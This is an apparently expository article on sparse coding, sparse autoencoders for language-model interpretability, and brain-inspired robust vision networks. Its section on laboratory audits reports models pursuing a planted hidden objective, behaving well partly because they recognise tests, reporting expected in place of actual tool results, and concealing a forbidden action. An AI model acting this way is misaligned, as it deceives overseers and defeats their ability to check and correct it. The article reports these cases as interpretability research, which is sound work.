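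The match with V1 was only approximate. The patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells, and the model did not explain complex cells or neurons that prefer one direction of movement. Convolutional networks also learn V1-like edge filters without any sparsity penalty, so the resemblance doesn't prove that V1 learns by sparse coding. Researchers also haven't settled how sparse cortical activity is. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* cites experiments that found sparse activity, dense activity or a mixture of the two.

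### Sparse coding in computer vision

Engineers found sparse coding useful for removing noise from photographs. A few dictionary patterns can describe an edge, but random noise needs many small coefficients, so setting small coefficients to zero removes most of the noise. In 2006 Michael Elad and Michal Aharon learned a dictionary from the noisy image itself and matched the best denoising methods of the time. Others used similar dictionaries to fill in missing parts of pictures and to sharpen small pictures.

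To recognise objects in images, engineers computed sparse codes for local parts of each image and passed them to a simple classifier. The best entry in the 2010 ImageNet competition averaged the predictions of six sparse-coding models. Its first choice was wrong for 47.1 per cent of test images, and its top five choices missed the right answer for 28.2 per cent. Two years later, AlexNet's error rates on the same test were about 10 percentage points lower. AlexNet learned all its layers together for classification, whereas the sparse-coding systems learned their dictionaries separately. Most of the field soon switched to AlexNet's approach, known as end-to-end training.

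In 2011, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng replaced the learned dictionary with patches picked at random from the training images, and a classifier using the resulting sparse codes did almost as well. The learned dictionary therefore mattered less than people had thought. The benefit came mostly from the thresholding and competition, and much less from learning patterns that resemble V1.

### Superposition

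A language model represents each piece of text internally as a list of numbers, typically several thousand. These lists are hard to interpret because most individual neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to one concept. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the network represents each concept as a direction in the space of possible activity, and fits in more directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap.

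For example, a two-dimensional plane can hold three directions spaced 120 degrees apart, each representing a concept. If one concept is active with a strength of 1, comparing the activity with each direction gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If two concepts are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network still identifies the right pair but at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once. It also works better in larger spaces, since two random directions of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03.

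In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that small artificial networks store features in superposition. The evidence for large models is less direct. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), also from Anthropic, describes superposition as a useful theory that "still isn't that tested".

### From image patches to language models

If a model's activity is a sparse sum of unknown directions, finding them is the problem that Olshausen and Field set themselves, with the activity taking the place of the image patch. A sparse autoencoder solves it approximately with a small network that has one very wide hidden layer. For activity x, it computes

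fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ) and x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

The first formula is the encoder, which determines how active each hidden unit is. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the activity from the active units. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The length ‖dᵢ‖ is there because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making fᵢ tiny and dᵢ very long.

Researchers call each hidden unit a feature, with activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ. The mathematics doesn't require a feature to mean anything. A person or another language model gives it a label afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

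The autoencoder keeps the 1996 objective but removes the competition between features. It computes all activations in one pass, so it may activate two overlapping features where Olshausen and Field's model would choose one. Learning separate encoder weights for each feature reduces this problem but cannot resolve every overlap. The penalty also makes strong features look weaker than they are, as when the soft threshold reduced 3 to 2.5. Templeton and colleagues think this shrinkage does significant harm. Newer designs avoid it, for example by keeping only the k strongest features (TopK) or by leaving values above a threshold unchanged (JumpReLU).

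The historical link to neuroscience is unusually well documented. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that started the current wave of work, cites Olshausen and Field's follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), as a source of its technique. Templeton and colleagues also trace this line of machine-learning research to Olshausen and Field. But the technique also draws on work outside neuroscience. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that Olshausen and Field built on earlier work on sparse representations and matching pursuit, a technique from signal processing.

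Neurons also had a different role in 1996, when they were the dictionary elements used to reconstruct an image. Now their activations are the data that the dictionary is used to reconstruct.

### Anthropic's features and circuits

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activity from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical piece of text, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activity.

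One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Another responded to many kinds of errors in computer code but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English. The researchers also used a second language model to judge 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and found the features significantly easier to interpret. For 82 per cent of the features checked, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so most features did not simply copy a neuron.

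Researchers can test whether a feature affects the model by steering with it, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value α while the model runs. This amounts to adding (α − fᵢ)dᵢ to the activity. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model started to describe itself as the bridge. Raising the code-error feature made the model produce a false error message for correct code. Raising a third feature, which responded to functions that add numbers, made the model answer 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2, as if the function added them.

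These experiments are good evidence that some labels describe both when a feature is active and what it does. But the researchers chose the examples partly because they were easy to interpret, and 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of 10 million pieces of text. The team thought it was probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with existing methods would take more computation than training the language model had taken.

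A list of features doesn't explain how the model gets from one to the next. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers addressed this with circuit tracing. They used a variant of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace part of the computation. They then graphed how active features influence one another on a particular prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California's changed the answer to Sacramento. The team reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even those graphs captured only part of the mechanism.

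### Comparisons with simpler methods

Sparse autoencoder features can steer a model, but that doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are the best way to find useful directions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with other methods on 500 concepts, using two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. In the detection test, each method had to pick out texts containing a concept. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero.

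| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is one of the simplest such methods. It subtracts the model's average activity over texts without the concept from its average activity over texts with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, learns a direction for both detection and steering.

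The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, while the autoencoder relied on labels that a language model had written for its features. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the labels caused much of the shortfall in detection, but steering did not improve. Templeton and colleagues had found that features steered better than simple difference directions, the reverse of Wu and colleagues' result, but they had computed those directions from only a few examples. An autoencoder may therefore have an advantage when labelled examples are very scarce.

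Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial defence. They labelled features in one of the same models by matching them to the topic tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. Steering with the selected features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, although that score comes from a different set of concepts, and prompting was still better. Their method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result shows that some features steer well, but not that an autoencoder will contain a good one for any given concept. Autoencoders with more features active at a time steered about as well, which raises a question about how much sparsity matters for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

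In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of sparse features on a more practical task, detecting harmful requests. They expected sparse features to have an advantage on unfamiliar data, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training set. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (phrasings designed to get past a model's safeguards), and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks.

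A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activity, was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoder's best single feature could not fit the training set. About 20 features together fit it but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activity, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some of the relevant information.

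The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field and made research on them a lower priority. It did find them useful for spotting formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, which a detector could have used to tell them apart. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports similar results on that kind of problem using simple methods without an autoencoder.

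### Whether the features belong to the model

Sparse autoencoders could do badly on such tasks and still reveal how a model works, but this is hard to check because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) therefore combined eight indirect measures and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders. Better reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, the usual sign of progress, didn't reliably improve the other scores. One design, Matryoshka, was slightly worse on the traditional measures but much better at separating independent concepts.

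The sparsity penalty causes part of the trouble. Every pig is a mammal, but representing a pig with both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature adds to the penalty twice. The autoencoder can reduce the penalty by learning a "mammal" feature that doesn't activate for pigs. Researchers call this problem "feature absorption". Someone who tested the "mammal" feature only on dogs and horses would reasonably give it that label and miss the exception.

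The measures also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two of the SAEBench scores could fall during training, so an untrained autoencoder could score better than a trained one. Differences between similar autoencoders clearly exceeded the noise on only 7 of 34 measures, and four of those measured reconstruction.

Another check is to apply the method to models that have learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models. This is possible because a random network still receives real text, and a feature that responds to one particular word is easy to label. High interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence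 that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness into the autoencoder instead. They used trained language models but fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or allowed the decoder directions to turn only slightly from a random start. These restricted autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on all four standard measures:

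| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Coates and Ng similarly found in 2011 that learned directions add surprisingly little in image dictionaries. But one of the restrictions is looser than it seems. A direction that must keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction, which is a lot in a space with thousands of dimensions.

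Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

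Repeated training runs also produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, only 30 per cent of the 131,000 features learned from the language model Llama 3 8B were shared across runs. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than the older kind with an absolute-value penalty, yet TopK did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, so consistency between runs does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the true features.

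The disagreement between runs may be less serious than 30 per cent suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and predict the next word. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of spelling or wording. Groups of these unstable features often span the same small region of the activity space in every run, but each run divides that region differently. An autoencoder's features are therefore one workable description of the model, and researchers should be wary of treating any single feature as a basic unit of its computation.

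### Use in laboratories and pre-release audits

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the good results with the bad. They argue that sparse autoencoders may be a poor way to act on concepts people already know, but are especially good at discovering ones they don't. A linear probe for harmful requests needs labelled examples, so somebody has to know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder produces millions of candidate concepts without labels. This distinction fits most of the evidence. But discovery by autoencoder should be compared with a person or a language model reading the same texts, and Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that simple alternatives can compete at discovery too.

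AI companies now use the tools mostly for discovery. In 2025 OpenAI's researchers studied why GPT-4o, after training on incorrect answers in one narrow area, began to misbehave in unrelated ones. By comparing the model's features before and after this training, they found one that had become more active, without having to guess beforehand that it existed. This feature was associated with morally questionable characters in the original training text. Turning it up in the original model produced similar misbehaviour, and turning it down in the altered model reduced the misbehaviour.

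In an auditing experiment the same year, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only prompt the model failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, so their success can't be attributed to the autoencoders alone.

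Anthropic then added interpretability to its checks on new models. Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, researchers looked for features that had grown stronger during the later stages of training. On Anthropic's own safety tests, some of the largest increases were in features related to fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model might be behaving well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed such internal signals, misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. Conversation with the model alone would not have shown how much its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

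The practice continued in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Auditors used features and circuit tracing to investigate oddities they had already noticed, such as cases where the model reported the result it expected instead of the one a tool had returned. Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview describes features related to concealment that were active while an early version covered up a forbidden action. These methods helped explain particular incidents, but they can't certify that a model is safe, because a harmful tendency may have no feature in the dictionary. The reports also don't compare audits with and without sparse autoencoders, so the autoencoders' contribution is hard to measure.

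Google DeepMind still uses sparse autoencoders alongside other tools. In December 2025 it released a large new collection of them for its open Gemma 3 models. To monitor its commercial Gemini models, however, it developed probes trained directly to detect misuse, a choice consistent with the results of its own earlier experiments.

### Transformers with few connections

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to interpret networks that have already been trained. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small transformers that were easier to interpret. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Cortical neurons also connect to only a tiny fraction of other neurons, but this sparse wiring differs from sparse coding, which limits how many elements are active.

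They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining parts were the circuit for that task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

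The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first layer responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit could do the task on its own, and removing its few connections made the rest of the network fail at it. Few findings from sparse autoencoders have passed such a strict test.

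Gao and colleagues estimated that these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Making the networks larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both ability and readability, but the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. Nobody could build a competitive language model this way at present. The team also began to link sparse models to ordinary ones so that people could study the sparse model instead, but this work is at an early stage.

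### Tuning curves, lesions and stimulation

Many other ways of studying artificial networks have counterparts in neuroscience. To measure a neuron's **tuning curve**, Hubel and Wiesel's successors showed an animal bars at many angles and plotted how strongly the neuron responded to each. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues did the same with apparent curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier. Each neuron responded most to curves at one angle, and together they covered all the angles. The group later used its account of how the detectors worked to set the weights of a small network by hand. This network gave similar responses, which is much stronger evidence for the account than the tuning curves alone.

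Researchers can ablate, or remove, part of a neural network to see what it does, much as a lesion study looks at what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues removed neurons from image classifiers one at a time and found that neurons with a clear preference for one category were no more important than those without. Researchers who focus on neurons with clear preferences may therefore be studying ones that matter little. Ablations can also make a component look less important than it is. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers from a language model and found that later layers partly made up for the loss, so the measured damage was smaller than a removed layer's normal contribution.

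Electrical stimulation of the brain is neuroscience's counterpart to steering a language model. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome passed a weak current through a group of neurons in a monkey's brain that respond to motion in one direction, and the monkey became more likely to report motion in that direction. Researchers who steer a language model have much more control than neuroscientists do, since they can record every neuron, repeat a trial exactly and change any value.

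However, perfect access to a system isn't enough to understand it, as Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer and, in a variant, the Atari games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers know exactly how it works. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

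Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and found that some were essential for only one game. Each transistor performs a simple operation that a particular game may happen to need, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong. A few transistors also had strong tuning curves for the brightness of the last point on the screen, although their function has no direct connection to brightness. Other methods revealed patterns in the chip's activity but did not show how it fetches an instruction, adds two numbers or stores the result.

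The comparison isn't entirely fair to neuroscience. A single fault can stop the chip, whereas brains and trained networks usually tolerate some damage. The study also used only three games as behaviours, and more varied tests would have exposed some of the false conclusions. But the right answer was known, which is almost never the case in studies of brains and language models. Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on such systems before trusting them elsewhere. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data provide such a test for sparse autoencoders, and on the realistic version even the best design missed more than half of the features.

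## Brain-like vision models and resistance to corrupted and adversarial images

Blur or static that barely affects human recognition can sharply reduce an image classifier's accuracy, and an attacker can often change its answer without visibly altering the picture. Several groups have tried to fix this by making networks more like the visual system. Some put a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1) in front of a network, some train networks to match recordings of neural activity in animals, and others add top-down feedback based on predictive coding. All three approaches have improved robustness, but many of the gains look smaller when tested against stronger attacks or compared with better baselines.

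### Noise, corruptions and attacks

Random noise changes every pixel independently, whatever the picture shows. Common corruptions imitate ordinary damage, such as blur, snow or heavy compression. The usual test for them, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity.

In an adversarial attack, the attacker instead looks for the change to an image that most increases the network's error. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and uses backpropagation to calculate how each pixel affects the error. The attacker must keep the change within a limit, often a maximum for every pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a limit of 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

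Tiny changes to an image can mislead a classifier because their effects add up. Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who raises each input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01 moves the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.03. The ratio between the two grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the worst case is nearly 400 times as large as the effect of a typical random change. Deep networks often behave as if they were linear when the changes are this small.

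In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) look to the brain for help with robustness partly because evolution may have given animals a preference for visual patterns that stay reliable when an image changes slightly. Many patterns in a photograph predict its category, but a slight change to the pixels can make some of them unreliable. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that works on the training images, including the unreliable ones.

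### A fixed model of V1

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared 30 image classifiers with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1. Networks whose internal activity better predicted the neurons' responses tended to be more accurate under very weak adversarial attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. The three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 responses best, but the correlation was still 0.73 without them.

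A correlation like this can't show that resembling V1 makes a network robust. Adversarial training had, after all, made networks more like V1 without anyone aiming for that. Dapello and colleagues therefore built the resemblance in. Their VOneNet replaces the first block of an ordinary convolutional network with a model of V1 whose weights never change:

1. **Filters.** The image passes through 512 Gabor filters, each a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges. The researchers drew the angles, stripe widths and sizes at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in primates.
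2. **Cells.** Half the channels act as simple cells and turn negative outputs into zero. The other half act as complex cells, which square the outputs of two filters with stripes a quarter of a cycle apart and add the results. If an edge shifts slightly and the two outputs change from 1 and 0 to 0.8 and 0.6, the sum is still 1.
3. **Noise.** Real neurons respond a little differently each time they receive the same input, and the variance of their spike counts is roughly equal to the mean. VOneNet copies this with random noise. A unit with an average activity of 0.25 spikes gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, twice its signal. The noise stays on during both training and use.

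The rest of the network trains in the usual way. The table compares a VOneNet based on ResNet50 with the plain ResNet50, with adversarial training, and with training on images that have specially chosen noise and altered textures. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Model | Attacked | Corrupted | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 75.6 |
| Adversarial training | 52.3 | 32.3 | 62.4 |
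| Noise and texture training | 17.3 | 52.6 | 74.1 |
| VOneNet | 51.1 | 40.0 | 71.7 |

Dapello and colleagues emphasise the average of the first two columns, where VOneNet beats adversarial training by 3 points. VOneNet also needs no compute-intensive extra training and loses less accuracy on unaltered images. But its improvement over ResNet50 is uneven, with a gain of 35 points against attacks and only about 1 point on corruptions.

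The attacks were also weak. Where the limit applied to each pixel, it was either one brightness step or a quarter of a step, and saving the image in an ordinary format would round away the smaller change. The researchers chose these limits because slightly stronger attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to almost zero, so the networks can't be compared. The limits are sensible for studying a correlation with V1, but a real attacker would have no reason to keep to them.

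In ablation tests, removing the noise lowered VOneNet's accuracy on attacked images by 31 points, far more than any other change, but slightly improved its accuracy on corrupted and unaltered images. Adding the same noise to the first block of a plain ResNet50 produced less than half of VOneNet's overall improvement. The V1 filters and the noise work better together than their separate effects would suggest.

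In another version, the researchers drew the filters' properties evenly from the biological range instead of matching the proportions found in primates. Resistance to attacks did not fall, but accuracy on corrupted images dropped by 1.1 points, which is nearly all of VOneNet's gain on corruptions. This fits with *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), a study of V1-like front ends that tested corruptions on small images. The exact mix of filters found in V1 therefore seems to contribute to VOneNet's small gain on corruptions but not to its large gain in resistance to attacks.

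### Adding the retina and the relay station

VOneNet leaves out the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay station between the eye and the cortex. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added a stage that models both to create EVNets. This stage first subtracts the image's average brightness from every pixel and divides the result by that average. A pixel of 0.6 in an image that averages 0.5 becomes 0.2. If the light dims by half, the pixel is 0.3 and the average is 0.25, so the result is still 0.2.

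Each filter in the next step responds to the difference in brightness or colour between a point and its surroundings. Another step divides each response by the local contrast, and the stage then adds its own noise. These steps run in two parallel pathways modelled on two types of cell, one sensitive to colour and the other only to brightness. The researchers tuned the settings to match six properties of real neurons, such as how much a large pattern suppresses a cell's response.

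Piper and colleagues also retrained a slightly modified VOneNet for comparison. The table shows the percentage of images each network classified correctly. In the last four rows, the attacker could change each pixel by up to the stated number of brightness steps.

| Images | ResNet50 | VOneNet | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.4 | 72.9 | 70.4 |
| Noise | 29.2 | 35.9 | 39.6 |
| Blur | 34.6 | 34.8 | 37.5 |
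| Weather | 36.1 | 32.6 | 30.6 |
| Digital damage | 49.5 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Attack, ¼ step | 23.4 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Attack, 1 step | 0.4 | 30.4 | 38.8 |
| Attack, 4 steps | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Attack, 16 steps | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The extra stage helps with noise, blur and mid-strength attacks. Each biological stage lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs and on images with snow, fog and other weather effects. The EVNet fails almost as badly as the others against an attack of four steps, which most people would still struggle to see.

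Gains on corruptions also depend on the network behind the front end. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, tested an earlier version of the front end on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of smaller images. It improved robustness to every category of corruption, including weather. But blur was the weakest category for the version based on ResNet18 and the strongest for the version based on VGG16, an older convolutional network.

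In the 2025 study, researchers removed EVNet's components one at a time. The contrast step and the brightness-only pathway contributed most to the match with V1, yet removing either had almost no effect on robustness. Removing the entire V1 block, VOneNet's main component, lowered the overall robustness score by only 0.3 points and improved accuracy on both corrupted and unaltered images. The two biological stages seem to overlap so much that one is nearly enough. Removing the colour pathway did the most damage, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by almost 10 points. Because the network had lost colour information, this result is weak evidence about the value of copying biology.

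A better baseline for corruptions is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Piper and colleagues used a method called PRIME, which applies random distortions. They scored each network on the average of its results for attacks, corruptions and unfamiliar styles such as drawings and cartoons. A plain ResNet50 trained with PRIME scored 36.5, slightly better than the EVNet's 36.1, and lost no accuracy on unaltered images. An EVNet trained with PRIME scored 42.7, so the two methods complement each other. But nearly all of the extra gain was against attacks, and the front end added 0.6 points on corruptions. With PRIME, the subcortical stage also added little, since a VOneNet scored 42.1.

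The Champalimaud Foundation's *Building an AI that “sees” like we do* (2025) describes plans to test EVNets on medical scans from different manufacturers' machines. This would be a useful new test because differences between scanners are not attacks and don't quite match the corruptions in ImageNet-C. It should also compare EVNets with PRIME or a similar method.

### Training on recordings from animals

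A front end contains only what researchers already know about V1. Another approach is to record from an animal's brain and use the recordings to train a network. While the network learns to classify images, a penalty pushes it to produce similar activity for any two images that produce similar activity in the animal.

*Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019) introduced this approach with recordings from mouse V1. Because single recordings are noisy, the researchers first trained a model to predict the neurons' responses, then used its predictions. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) used neural data more directly, training one network to both classify images and predict the responses of macaque neurons. Mineault and colleagues compiled results from these and similar studies. Gains are in percentage points over the same network trained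 without neural data.

| Recordings | Images shown to the animals | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1, 8,000 neurons | 5,100 | Random noise, grey CIFAR-10 | 22.5 |
| Mouse V1, 8,000 neurons | 5,100 | Random noise, grey CIFAR-100 | 12.9 |
| Macaque IT, 188 neurons | 2,880 | Attack of about ¼ step, similar images | 20.9 |
| Macaque IT, 188 neurons | 2,880 | Attack of about ½ step, unfamiliar photographs | 11.1 |
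| Macaque V1, 458 neurons | 24,075 | Corruptions, Tiny ImageNet | 9.0 |

The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is a higher visual area important for recognising objects. Mineault and colleagues' table also includes VOneNet, with 102 neurons, but Dapello and colleagues used those neurons only to score networks, not to train them.

A few hundred neurons can make a surprisingly large difference, but control experiments suggest that the information in the recordings accounts for only part of it. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) describes a similar penalty based on about 100 V1 neurons per monkey. Shuffled recordings improved accuracy as much as real ones, to within 0.4 points, but the real recordings gave better protection against adversarial attacks.

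The result from mice has a simpler explanation. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) compared the similarities derived from mouse V1 with the similarities between the raw pixels of the same images, and found a correlation of 0.83. Using the pixel similarities in place of the neural ones gave comparable robustness without any recordings. Mice have much blurrier vision than monkeys or people, which may be why their V1 mostly reflects the broad pattern of light and dark. Training a network to give images with similar pixels similar representations is a reasonable way to stop small changes from having large effects, and an engineer could have thought of it without data from mice.

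None of these methods comes close to a dedicated defence. In the 2019 mouse study, the network trained on neural data scored 0.0034 on a measure of robustness to small changes in every pixel, while the best defence of the time scored 0.029.

### A robust network in place of the brain

Mineault and colleagues used a simulation to test how much this kind of training could achieve with much better data. In place of a brain, they used an artificial network made robust through adversarial training. They could record from this "teacher" without limit or noise. A "student" network then learned either from the teacher's labels alone or from the labels plus a penalty that made its internal similarities match the teacher's. The student saw only unaltered examples, as the animals had.

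The main test used MNIST-1D, a set of artificial one-dimensional signals that takes very little time to train on. With the smallest training set, the students' accuracy under attack was:

- 45 per cent with labels alone,
- 62 per cent with matched representations,
- 68 per cent with adversarial training.

Matching a robust teacher therefore does transfer robustness, even though the student never sees an attack. This makes the gains from animal recordings more believable. But adversarial training was better still, and combining the two added at most 1 point. (Mineault and colleagues note that even 1 point may be worth having, since getting it from adversarial training alone can take about twice the computation.)

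They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with noise added to the teacher's signals. As the noise increased, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. Real recordings are noisy, cover a tiny share of the neurons and come from a brain organised quite differently from the student, so they should give a smaller benefit than this ideal teacher did. Mineault and colleagues suggest reducing the noise with detailed models of the visual system trained on many recordings. They still see only a "rather narrow" direct path from neural data to robust networks, and put more hope in learning how the brain forms robust representations.

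### Predictive feedback

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added top-down feedback based on predictive coding to networks that could already classify images. They left the forward weights alone and trained new backward connections so that each layer could reconstruct the activity of the layer below. When the network sees an image, it first makes an ordinary forward pass. Each layer then updates its activity several times:

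new activity = β × input from below + λ × prediction from above + (1 − β − λ) × old activity − α × error gradient.

The last term adjusts the layer to improve its prediction of the layer below. The researchers initially set β to 0.8, λ to 0.1 and α to 0.01.

Suppose noise has raised a neuron's input to 1, while the layer above predicts 0.5. Ignoring the error term, the neuron moves from 1 to 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.95 and settles at about 0.94 if the other signals stay the same. The correction is small, but every layer makes one, and the predictions improve as the layers above become less noisy. Choksi and colleagues found that the network's reconstruction of a noisy image moved closer to the clean original, although the backward connections had learned only from clean images.

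This design has a built-in baseline, because before the first update the network gives exactly the same answers as the original. Feedback improved the accuracy of both VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, a more recent convolutional network, on images with random noise. It improved average performance across 19 types of corruption only after the researchers tuned the settings for the task. On ResNets, they had trouble finding settings that worked for every type of noise.

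Feedback also made attacks somewhat less successful on average, though in a few cases it made them more successful. The tests included an attack that needs only the network's answers, not its gradients. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks "remain far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses".

In *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021) compared a small network with feedback to ordinary networks with larger filters, more features or more layers. The network with feedback did better at every level of noise, so its advantage didn't come merely from having more weights. But the comparison was biased in its favour, because the researchers tuned the feedback settings on noisy images and trained the ordinary networks only on clean ones.

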